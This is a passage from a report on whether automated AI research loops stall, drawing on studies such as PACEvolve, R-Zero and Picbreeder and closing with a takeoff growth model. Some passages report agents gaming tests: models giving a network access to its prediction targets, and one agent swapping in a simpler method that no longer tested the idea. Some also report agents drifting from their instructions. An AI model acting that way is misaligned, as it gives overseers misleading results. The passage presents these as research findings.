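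Newer systems use teams of agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) reports better quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Gemini 4 agents developed these algorithms and proved them correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the largest efficiency gain was 290-fold, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). In another system, Station, agents from several model families choose their own directions without a coordinator and have obtained new results on five open problems in mathematics (Blanco, *Station*, 2026).

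These loops clearly produce valuable results before any stall. But Google DeepMind's list of AlphaEvolve's gains doesn't show how the scores rose over time or how many searches found nothing, so we can't tell from it how long the loop keeps improving on one problem. People kept choosing new problems for AlphaEvolve, so it could have stalled on each one soon after the reported gain and still have the same record.

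### Searches that get stuck early

To see whether loops stall, researchers have to run them many times on the same problem. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in more than 200 experiments of 1,000 steps each. In one task, the language model had to work out an equation for the acceleration of an oscillator from synthetic data. In ten trials, a search that had not found a good equation early was unlikely to find one later.

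Yan and colleagues identify three ways in which such loops fail:

- **Context pollution.** The loop gives the model a summary of earlier attempts. Most attempts fail, so the summary fills up with failures, and the model keeps proposing variations on flawed ideas.
- **Mode collapse.** The model prefers ideas similar to those it has just read. It keeps refining one approach and stops exploring others.
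- **Weak collaboration.** Many loops run several searches in parallel and periodically replace the worst with a copy of the best. The schedule is fixed, so it ignores whether a search needs help at that moment.

PACEvolve has a remedy for each. To keep the model's input useful, it lists ideas separately from the experiments that test them, summarises old experiments, and drops weak ideas but keeps a record of them so that the model doesn't try them again.

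To detect mode collapse, PACEvolve tracks how fast a search is improving. Let $s_t$ be the lowest error found by step $t$, and $r$ the error the search is aiming for. When the search finds a new best solution, its relative progress is the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

$$R_t = \frac{s_{t-1} - s_t}{s_{t-1} - r}.$$

PACEvolve measures the progress of each step, $R_t$, as the fraction of the remaining gap between the best error so far and a target $r$ that the step closes. If the step doesn't lower the best error, $R_t$ is zero. When $r$ is zero, cutting the error from 0.10 to 0.08 gives an $R_t$ of 0.2, and so does cutting it from 0.0010 to 0.0008, so small gains late in a search don't look like a stall. PACEvolve keeps a running average of $R_t$. When the average gets too low, the search either returns to an earlier state, usually one near the beginning, and discards what came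 after, or borrows from a parallel search that is doing better.

The table shows the results of ten runs per system on the oscillator task. Each score is the base-10 logarithm of the error, so a score one point lower means a tenth of the error.

| System | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
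| PACEvolve, two parallel searches | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

PACEvolve did better on all three measures, but luck still mattered a great deal. Its worst run had about 3,000 times the error of its best, even though both used the same model, task and number of steps.

Yan and colleagues also added the remedies one at a time. Cleaning up the model's input improved the average and the best runs but not the worst, because the loop still never dropped its leading idea, even when it was a dead end. Backtracking improved the worst runs but slightly hurt the best, since it left less time for refining good ideas. Letting searches borrow from each other kept the benefit of backtracking and raised the average.

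How much a loop can gain also depends on how much people have left to find. PACEvolve's version of one graphics-chip routine ran 17 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, but PACEvolve failed to beat PyTorch at multiplying large matrices, which engineers have optimised heavily. It also worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level in the shortest time. Earlier entries had cut the time from about 2,700 seconds to 142.8. PACEvolve made four kinds of improvement, including better data loading and a new way to set some initial weights, and reached 140.2 seconds, a gain of 1.8%. Because there was so little left to gain, this small improvement doesn't show that the loop was stalling.

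### Search found better recipes, but retraining found safer ones

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from weaker baselines, which left more room for improvement. A language model writes research ideas in plain language, a second step turns each idea into code, and a cluster of graphics chips runs the experiments and returns a score. The researchers put no limits on the ideas, which ranged from adjusting settings to designing new training algorithms.

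The system had two tasks: training a small model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time, and a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Each search lasted ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round on the mathematics task and 80 on the speedrun. After the first round, the system generated some ideas by combining earlier successes and others by departing from what had been tried. The share of combinations grew over time.

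| | Mathematics accuracy | Speedrun time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best found by search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

On the mathematics task, the search narrowly beat the human result, which came from students on a Stanford course. On the speedrun, the search nearly halved the time, but people had got it more than nine times faster than that. The search also beat generating the same number of ideas and picking the best, so the model made some use of earlier results.

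Si and colleagues ran the search with three models. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to stop improving early, while Claude-4.5-Opus kept finding better solutions. But a model that keeps improving doesn't always end up ahead. Sonnet reached 69.4% on the mathematics task in round 2 by simplifying the training method and tuning its settings, and never beat that score. Opus proposed almost only new algorithms, and its best result on the task was 61.6%.

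*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the study's two lead authors, concludes more hopefully that AI can search a larger space of algorithms than people can explore by hand. That is compatible with early saturation, because a large space doesn't help much if the model keeps returning to the same part of it.

Si and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which retrains a model to produce more of whatever scored well, using Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write the ideas. The average score of its ideas rose on the speedrun and on the mathematics task, where it went from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training. The best score in each round fluctuated without improving on either task.

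On the speedrun, the model converged on two simple ideas: replacing one standard method of rescaling signals inside the network with another, and averaging several saved copies of the network. These two made up 51 of every 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

The scoring rule encouraged this because it gave zero to any idea whose code failed to run. Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and scores 0.50 when it does, while an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and scores 0.65. Their average scores are about 0.48 and 0.26, so training favours the simple idea, even though only the ambitious one can reach 0.65. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, and that the model's reasoning became shorter during training. They briefly tried rewarding longer answers and penalising similar ideas, but neither helped noticeably in the first few rounds.

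Retraining therefore raised the quality of a typical idea, but a research loop depends on rare breakthroughs. The experiment used one relatively small model and a standard training method, so other forms of reinforcement learning may not narrow a model's ideas in this way.

### Picbreeder without the people

Both studies measured progress with a score. A loop without a fixed score makes it easier to see what a model explores on its own. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, was such a loop, with people making the choices. Each image came from a small neural network that computed the colour of each point from its position. A user picked appealing images, the site mutated their networks to make new images, and the user picked again. Users could publish what they found, and others could continue from there. No one set a goal, but the collection came to include recognisable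 animals, faces and vehicles.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced its users with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. In each session, the model looked at 100 images from the shared archive, either chose one to continue from or started from scratch, and then went through 20 generations of 15 images. It then published its favourite. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every setting six times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

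They compared the results with the human archive on several measures. Recognisability is how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 everyday things. Visual spread is how different its images look, and spread of meaning is how different the images' descriptions are. Higher is better for all three.

| Who chose the images | Recognisability | Visual spread | Spread of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
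| Model, remembering one step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Same, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model without memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model remembering ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With its standard settings, the model found more recognisable images than random choice did, but its archive was hardly more varied. It often published dozens of slight variations on one image, kept returning to the same few ancestors, and rarely started from scratch.

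Earle and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding random choices increased variety, but adding many made the images harder to recognise. Giving the model a memory of one step helped it detect when it was repeating itself, but a memory of ten steps made the repetition worse. In several of the ten-step runs, the model published large numbers of near-identical soda cans seen from above. Showing it the whole session restored some variety, but in those runs the model was also told to explain what was new about each image, which may account for the improvement.

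Giving the model many personalities worked best. Another language model wrote 1,000 character descriptions, and each session used one of them. With only ten personalities, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One of the ten, told to look for the colour of terracotta, produced many nearly identical red-brown squares. With 1,000, a session was more likely to have to start from an image that didn't suit its personality.

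By these measures, 1,000 personalities nearly matched people overall and slightly exceeded them on spread of meaning. But 10% to 20% of the images in these archives were unrecognisable, noisy grey patterns, which still scored as varied. Earle and colleagues judge that the human archive is still more evocative and refined. In one human lineage, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car. A model lineage also reached a car, but through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. People seemed to take bigger leaps between images yet still end up with sharp ones, and none of the remedies reproduced this combination.

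The judgement about quality is partly a matter of taste, and the study has only one human archive for comparison. A newer model may not solve the problem either. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because it was even more prone to keep refining particular images.

### Training on its own questions and answers

Some loops retrain a model on questions and answers that it generates itself, which could remove the need for human data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, show how this can make a model worse. They studied R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model, the Questioner, writes problems and another, the Solver, answers them. Each round goes as follows:

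1. The Questioner writes problems and earns the most for those on which the Solver agrees with itself about half the time.
2. The Solver answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct.
3. The Solver trains on the problems of middling difficulty, with the most common answers as its guide.

No outside source checks the answers. If the Solver makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, that mistake wins the vote and is treated as correct, and training makes it more frequent. The method also selects problems on which the Solver's answers are divided, so the vote is likely to be less reliable on them.

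The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 problems it had not trained on. The last column gives the number of different correct ways the model found to solve a problem in eight attempts.

| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
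| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy rose a little until round 4, then fell well below its round 2 level. The model also lost ways of solving problems, so it solved fewer problems even with eight attempts at each.

To explain the decline, the study introduces *learnable information gain*, which measures how much new material a round contains. After each round, the researchers train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's text, compared with the text it has just learned. If $\bar{\ell}(D)$ is the average prediction error on a set of text $D$, the gain in round $t$ is

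$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1}).$$

If the small model has learned the distribution of the earlier text, $P_{t-1}$, exactly, this works out as

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1}),$$

where the first term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $H$ measures the variety within each.

Suppose one round contains four kinds of problem in equal numbers. Predicting which kind comes next takes two bits. If the next round has the same mix, it still takes two bits, so the gain is zero. If the next round contains only two of the four kinds, the small model still assigns equal probability to all four, so prediction again takes two bits. The gain is zero because the distribution has moved by one bit but also lost one bit of variety. A gain of zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the loop is narrowing to fewer of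 the kinds of problem it already had. A kind of problem that was rare in the first round would require more than two bits and raise the gain.

In R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and then stayed near zero while accuracy fell. The model was still training, but on material it could already produce, which made its most common solutions even more common. In all six methods tested, the gain dropped below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

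The proposed remedy gives more weight to unfamiliar material and stops training when the gain stays low for two rounds. It raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 50.2 to 53.6, and adding problems from outside the loop raised the average to 55.7. Stopping training prevented the collapse, but only the outside problems let the model keep improving after its own problems stopped helping.

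The main experiments used models with four and eight billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. The danger is also greatest when a model grades its own answers. If a proof checker or a working experiment determines which answers are right, a shared mistake doesn't enter the training data, although the problems could still become repetitive.

### Six days on an open research question

All the loops so far had a well-defined task, but much of AI research involves deciding what to test, which evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using two research questions from then unpublished papers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new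 data differ from the training data of a model for tables.

For each question, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for its own computation and additional credit for GPUs. The model ran in OpenClaw, an open program for controlling agents, with full access to a computer and the internet. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the papers.

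They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents had done the engineering without difficulty: they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues describe five failures:

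1. **Poor judgement about the standard of evidence.** The agents dismissed promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.
2. **Uncreative responses to problems.** AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
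3. **Little backtracking.** One agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never found a new direction.
4. **Poor use of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though they could check their budgets at any time.
5. **Instruction drift.** The agents gradually stopped following rules about paper length and exploration. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

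Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. That agent found a better dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way. It also managed its budget badly, this time by spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

These are only two projects. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The set-up also required a paper, so an agent couldn't report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate over recursive self-improvement, which could have influenced the study. They also leave open how much progress AI companies can make by working only on tasks with a clear score.

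A comparison with slightly older models suggests that some failures disappear quickly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce papers automatically with models from 2025. Three failed, often because of engineering problems. In one, the coding agent was supposed to combine two complex methods, but when training ran slowly, it switched to a simpler, more familiar method that no longer tested the original idea. The agents in the six-day study mostly overcame engineering obstacles but still showed poor judgement. The tasks and set-ups differed, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

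The six-day study covers models from mid-2026. It could not include Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. The researchers planned further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Which failures have a precedent in digital evolution?

None of these studies set out to compare AI loops with artificial life, so the comparisons below are this report's own. The mechanisms are similar, but that doesn't prove a common cause.

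| Failure in an AI loop | Closest precedent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A search keeps refining its leading idea | Selection discards stepping stones | Well; backtracking helps, much as an archive does |
| Retraining favours ideas that always run | Evolved mutation rates settle too low for long-term adaptation | Well; both avoid failures now at the expense of later gains |
| A model trains on its own mistakes | Chromaria without a minimal criterion | Partly; a test exists, but the model supplies the answers |
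| An agent rejects good hypotheses after a weak experiment | A test that is too strict | Partly; the experiments were also unreliable |
| Old failures in the input steer new ideas | None | Digital organisms don't read a record of failed mutants |
| A model keeps choosing similar images | None | Random mutation has no preferences |
| An agent forgets instructions or misjudges its budget | None | Digital organisms have no plan to follow |

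As in artificial life, AI research loops have also produced good scores without the ability the test was meant to measure. While Si and colleagues were developing their speedrun task, models several times gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to change the test, as Sims did when his creatures fell over instead of walking. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in the six-day study.

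Many automated research systems meet the conditions under which a fixed test can cause trouble. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 21 such systems. In 17, a single score decided what to keep, and in 15, all the checking came from inside the loop, for example from the same family of models or from a benchmark. They also describe exceptions in which a laboratory experiment or a proof checker had to confirm a result before the loop could treat it as valid, so they regard these weaknesses as design choices rather than an unavoidable consequence of automation.

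The failures that have no precedent in artificial life come from the language model, not from the cycle of proposing, testing and keeping, so better models might remove them without changing the loop. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving where two other models levelled off, but Gemini 3 Pro explored Picbreeder less well than its predecessor.

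## How far does the comparison with artificial life hold?

Some failures of AI research loops look much like failures of digital evolution. The argument's third premise is the stronger claim that these loops share the features that made digital worlds stagnate. AI research differs from Tierra in several obvious ways, but a difference counts against the premise only if it removes a cause of stagnation or delays stagnation long enough to matter.

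### Informed proposals and blind mutation

Variation in Tierra came from random bit flips. A language model has trained on much of what people have written about programming and mathematics, so its proposals avoid most of the changes that would obviously fail. This weakens one of the best-tested causes of stagnation. Avida never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions, because random mutation is very unlikely to assemble so many parts at once. A language model can write EQU directly, as can a programmer who knows some logic.

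A model's proposals tend to cluster, as they did when a model took over from Picbreeder's human users. Knowing what has worked makes a model more likely to propose familiar ideas and may make it less likely to propose strange ones. Suppose there are two possible improvements, one familiar and one strange, and random mutation finds each once in a million tries. A language model might find the familiar one once in ten tries and the strange one once in a hundred million. It would be 100,000 times faster at finding the first and 100 times slower at finding the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how informed proposals could lead to a quick burst of progress and then a stall.

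A lot therefore depends on whether models can find ideas that people had not. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

### Hundreds of new proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372, or about 234, are full solutions, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases.

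A problem can stay open because nobody has had the necessary idea, or because nobody has combined known ideas in the right way. The release seems to include both kinds of problem. One paper proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing region. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof in the release that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Yet Leech and colleagues are unsure how original the zeta result is. The paper proves a new sieve (a method for counting numbers such as primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

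Other proofs look stranger. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof. She wrote that the model's proof of the conjecture "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes that researchers had been using. The model also solved a problem about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Most experts expected the opposite answer, so a model that only followed expert opinion would have been looking for the wrong one.

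Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which predates the release, attributes even the most impressive AI results to known techniques and says that developing new theory would be a significant step. In messages she sent on the night of the release, one expert judged on a first reading that the new code goes somewhat beyond known techniques; it is still not a new branch of mathematics.

The release also provides less evidence about stagnation than its size suggests. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). They therefore test how good the model's proposals are, but not what happens when a loop builds on its own results for months, which is when digital worlds stagnated.

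Some results show signs of building on each other. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its proof depends on two other papers from the release. Four more papers cite the zeta result. Errors can also spread from one paper to those that depend on it. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

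### People wrote the questions

People gave the model its problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026).

A list of 4,000 open problems could be exhausted, just as a population could exhaust Avida's list of rewarded functions. Mathematicians are nowhere near the end of their list, and a proof often suggests further questions. But someone has to recognise which of those questions are worth asking, and much of modern mathematics consists of doing this. William Thurston found a new way of thinking about three-dimensional shapes, and Grigori Perelman later proved the Poincaré conjecture using a method Richard Hamilton had developed. The AI work in the October release is closer to Perelman's proof of a known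 conjecture than to Thurston's new way of thinking.

This matters less for AI research than for mathematics, at least for a while. People have already asked how to make the next model cheaper to train, and that question stays open after each answer. An AI research loop could work on it for years without having to invent another question. The loop would run into trouble if progress came to depend on a question nobody had thought to ask. The six-day study of open-ended research, in which agents chose their own experiments and gave up on ideas too soon, suggests that present models would handle this badly.

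### Has scale alone ever restored novelty?

Most digital worlds were tiny. AI companies use far more computing power and are adding to it. If digital worlds stagnated because they were small, automated AI research loops might not stagnate.

The results from artificial life are mostly discouraging. Extra trials did not produce the EQU logic function in Avida, longer runs did not stop the original POET from stagnating, and extra space did not stop the fastest-spreading patterns from taking over Chan's Lenia world. Geb kept gaining complexity as it grew, but only by a fixed amount each time its size doubled.

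In all of these systems, though, extra computing power provided more room or more trials of the same kind of mutation. AI companies can also use it to train a better model, which changes the quality of every later proposal. Tierra had no equivalent, since a bigger soup didn't improve its bit flips.

The mathematics results suggest that the quality of the model matters a lot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in the October release took between $100 and $1,000 of computing, too little to pay for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. (The zeta result was an exception to the standard procedure and probably cost much more.) If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, all 4,000 problems together would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented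 results on ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. The increase from ten results to 372 in two months doesn't measure how fast the models improved, because the company chose what to attempt and publish each time. But people had worked on many of these problems for decades, and more attempts by a much weaker model would probably not have solved them.

Experience with bigger digital worlds is a poor guide to what better models will do. The optimistic case still requires each model to be good enough to help produce a better one, and the models' output to stay varied as they improve. Gemini 3 Pro's results in Picbreeder show that this variety isn't automatic.

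### What still comes in from outside

The digital worlds of artificial life mostly took in nothing new once someone had set the rules and started the run. AI research continually takes in new data, new chips, user complaints and human decisions, any of which could get a stalled loop improving again. In the R-Zero study, for instance, outside problems kept a model improving after the problems generated inside the loop had stopped helping.

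Automation removes some of these inputs and leaves others:

| Input from outside | Would it survive full automation of research? |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers and experiments that can reject a wrong answer | Yes |
| New chips and data centres | Yes, but on their own schedule |
| Requests and complaints from users | Yes, as long as people use the products |
| New writing by people | Partly, as AI produces more of the available text |
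| Human choices about what to study and when to give up | No |

The right-hand column is inferred, because no study has measured how much each input contributes. It suggests that a fully automated loop would be less isolated from outside feedback than Tierra, since proof checkers and tests on real chips would still reveal bad ideas.

The last row is the worrying one, because some of the best results in artificial life, including Picbreeder's images and Lenia's richest creatures, involved human choice. Other contact with the outside world has been less effective. Network Tierra ran on a changing network of real computers and produced one additional type of cell. If human taste was what mattered, full automation would remove it, except for whatever a model has learned of it from human writing.

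Speed also makes a loop more sealed. If new chips arrive once a year, a laboratory that needs a month for each round of research completes 12 rounds per generation of chips, while an automated one that needs a day completes 365. Both get the same amount of outside help, but the faster loop spreads it over about thirty times as many rounds.

### Culture as a second open-ended system

Biologists and artificial life researchers usually cite the biosphere as proof that open-ended evolution is possible. Channon and colleagues write that human culture seems to be another real-world example, and *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, by Borg and colleagues, argues this at length.

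Culture here means information that passes between individuals through social learning. It evolves, but differently from genes. An idea can have any number of sources, rather than at most two genetic parents. Ideas also spread between unrelated people, while genes pass mainly from parent to child. And an idea can change many times within one person's life.

Culture is *cumulative* when people keep modifications and modify them further. Borg and colleagues imagine a group that catches fish by hitting them with rocks. Someone throws the rock instead, then someone ties a fibre to it to pull it back. Later members use several rocks and fibres together, and eventually drop the rocks and connect the fibres into a net. This is *tall* evolution, in which each step depends on the one before. *Wide* evolution adds unrelated traditions, such as poisoning the water or trapping fish in a tidal pool. Borg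 and colleagues suspect that open-endedness needs both, because separate traditions supply parts for new combinations. A car, for example, combines the low friction of rolling wheels with the energy of burning fuel.

Culture alone doesn't guarantee any of this. On one theory, discussed by Borg and colleagues, great apes have a "zone of latent solutions", the behaviours that any able-bodied ape could work out alone. Seeing another ape use a tool may draw attention to the right materials, but the learner then reinvents the technique instead of copying it. Ape culture therefore stays within that zone. Humans moved beyond it, probably because they could copy know-how, and language and teaching helped. Early culture also created safe places for the young to learn, which favoured better learners, who could then carry more culture.

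The evidence that human culture is unbounded is less formal than the evidence that the biosphere is. Patent records show new traditions and long sequences of improvements, but Borg and colleagues want researchers to apply the activity statistics to the many other cultural records. They also leave open whether parts of human culture are bounded.

### Is automated research more like culture?

An automated research loop resembles human culture in its mechanics. A language model can combine ideas from thousands of papers in one proposal, agents can share findings in a forum, and a loop can revise an idea many times without waiting for a new generation. The comparison with culture also addresses the common worry that a loop built on a frozen model must soon run out of new ideas. Human brains have changed little in the last few thousand years, but human knowledge has grown enormously because each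 generation adds to the store of things people can learn from. An AI loop can build up a similar store of code, notes and proofs.

It is harder to say whether that store grows beyond the model's own repertoire. A loop that keeps sampling from one model, summarises the results badly and starts again resembles ape culture as the latent-solutions theory describes it, because each attempt reinvents something the model could already produce. The hyperagents that wrote and consulted their own records are closer to the human pattern, and so are papers that rely on other papers from the same release, but these chains are short. The NanoGPT speedrun is a longer one. Its human contestants, who could start from one another's published records, cut the training time far more than the automated search by Si and colleagues did in ten rounds.

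People also differ from each other more than copies of one model do. Specialists with different training try different things, and their separate traditions later combine. Giving a model 1,000 personalities reproduced some of this variety in Picbreeder, and the Station project uses several families of models. Neither shows that a society of AI researchers would stay varied for years.

A culture also needs someone to pass results on. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 17 million lines of Lean code, which nobody has read in full. It also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to put less weight on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining proofs and finding better ones. If AI systems could do this for each other, human readers might stop being a bottleneck. Otherwise,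 AI results may pile up without becoming stepping stones for later work.

Culture is therefore a better model for automated research than Tierra is, but it doesn't settle the third premise, because human culture became unbounded while several animal cultures apparently did not.

### A finite number of gains may be enough

Artificial life researchers wanted endless variety, whereas AI companies want better AI, and a limited number of large improvements might be enough for them. Soros and colleagues cite a standard definition of creativity that requires only that something be both novel and valuable. A system could meet that definition a hundred times and then stop permanently. This would disappoint an artificial life researcher, but the results might still transform AI.

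In the study by Si and colleagues, Claude-4.5-Sonnet's search on the mathematics task stalled early but still slightly beat the best human result, while the speedrun search ended far behind people. Knowing that a system will stall is therefore not enough to predict whether it will stall above or below human level.

For example, suppose human researchers score 100 on some scale, an AI system scores 80, and each round of improvement adds 20% less than the round before. If the first round adds 6 points, all the rounds together add at most $6/(1-0.8) = 30$, so the system passes 100 in the fifth round and levels off near 110. If the first round adds 3 points, the limit is 95 and the system never reaches 100. Both systems stagnate, and their curves have the same shape.

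One objection to treating finite gains as enough is that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, as Hughes and colleagues argue. Their definition of open-endedness, which is based on what an observer can learn, suggests why. If people could predict everything a system discovers, it would hardly be ahead of them, so its results have to be novel. People also have to be able to learn from those results, or they would struggle to tell discoveries from noise. Hughes and colleagues thought that open-ended systems built on large pretrained models offered a path to superhuman AI, so they did not mean this argument as a reason for pessimism.

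The argument is convincing about temporary novelty but less convincing about endless novelty. The definition requires that there always be a later result that is harder to predict. An AI system that overtook every human researcher, made ten years' worth of surprising discoveries and then stopped would fail that condition but still be superhuman. The learnability condition may also be too strict, because people can be sure that a result is right before they have learned much from it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, as McBurnett notes, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

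The objection still raises one concern, which is that a loop whose ideas cluster around human knowledge could stall just short of human level. This could happen if the last improvements needed to overtake people are ones that no person would think of. The October proofs make this less likely, because at least a few of them seem to contain ideas that experts had not considered. But improvements to AI can be harder to check than proofs. A mathematician can check a proof with Lean, whereas finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take months and a great deal of money.

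## What would a plateau do to forecasts of AI takeoff?

An AI research loop might overtake human researchers before it stalls, so a takeoff forecast depends on how far the loop gets first and how long that takes. Many recent forecasts use a version of the same small growth model from economics. Each kind of stagnation found in artificial life corresponds to a different change in this model, and some changes affect a forecast far more than others.

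### The standard model

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the model to the economist Charles Jones. In Jones's 1995 theory, ideas get harder to find, and a growing population of researchers makes up for it. In the AI version, $S$ is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and $L$ is the amount of research labour:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

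The constant $\delta$ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to parallel effort. If $\lambda = 0.8$, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 74% instead of 100%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 1$, the same team's percentage gains halve each time software efficiency doubles.

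The feedback begins when AI can do the research itself, the situation that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study. If $C$ is the computing power available for research, then $L = CS$, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Holding $C$ fixed and collecting the constants into $k$ gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k S^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, as long as effort has been growing steadily. At $r = 1.2$, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3. The better software then supplies 2.3 times as much labour, which is more than the doubling that produced it, so the next round goes faster. At $r = 0.7$ the multiple is only 1.6, and the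 next round goes more slowly. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$. His version and this one both pass 1 at the same point, where $\lambda = \beta$.)

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of AI labour, not of intelligence. In the model, better software gives a laboratory more researchers of the same quality, but AI could also make each of them smarter. He therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound.

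### Five doublings at three values of r

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before.

| $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 23 months | 35 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 47.5 months | 182 months |

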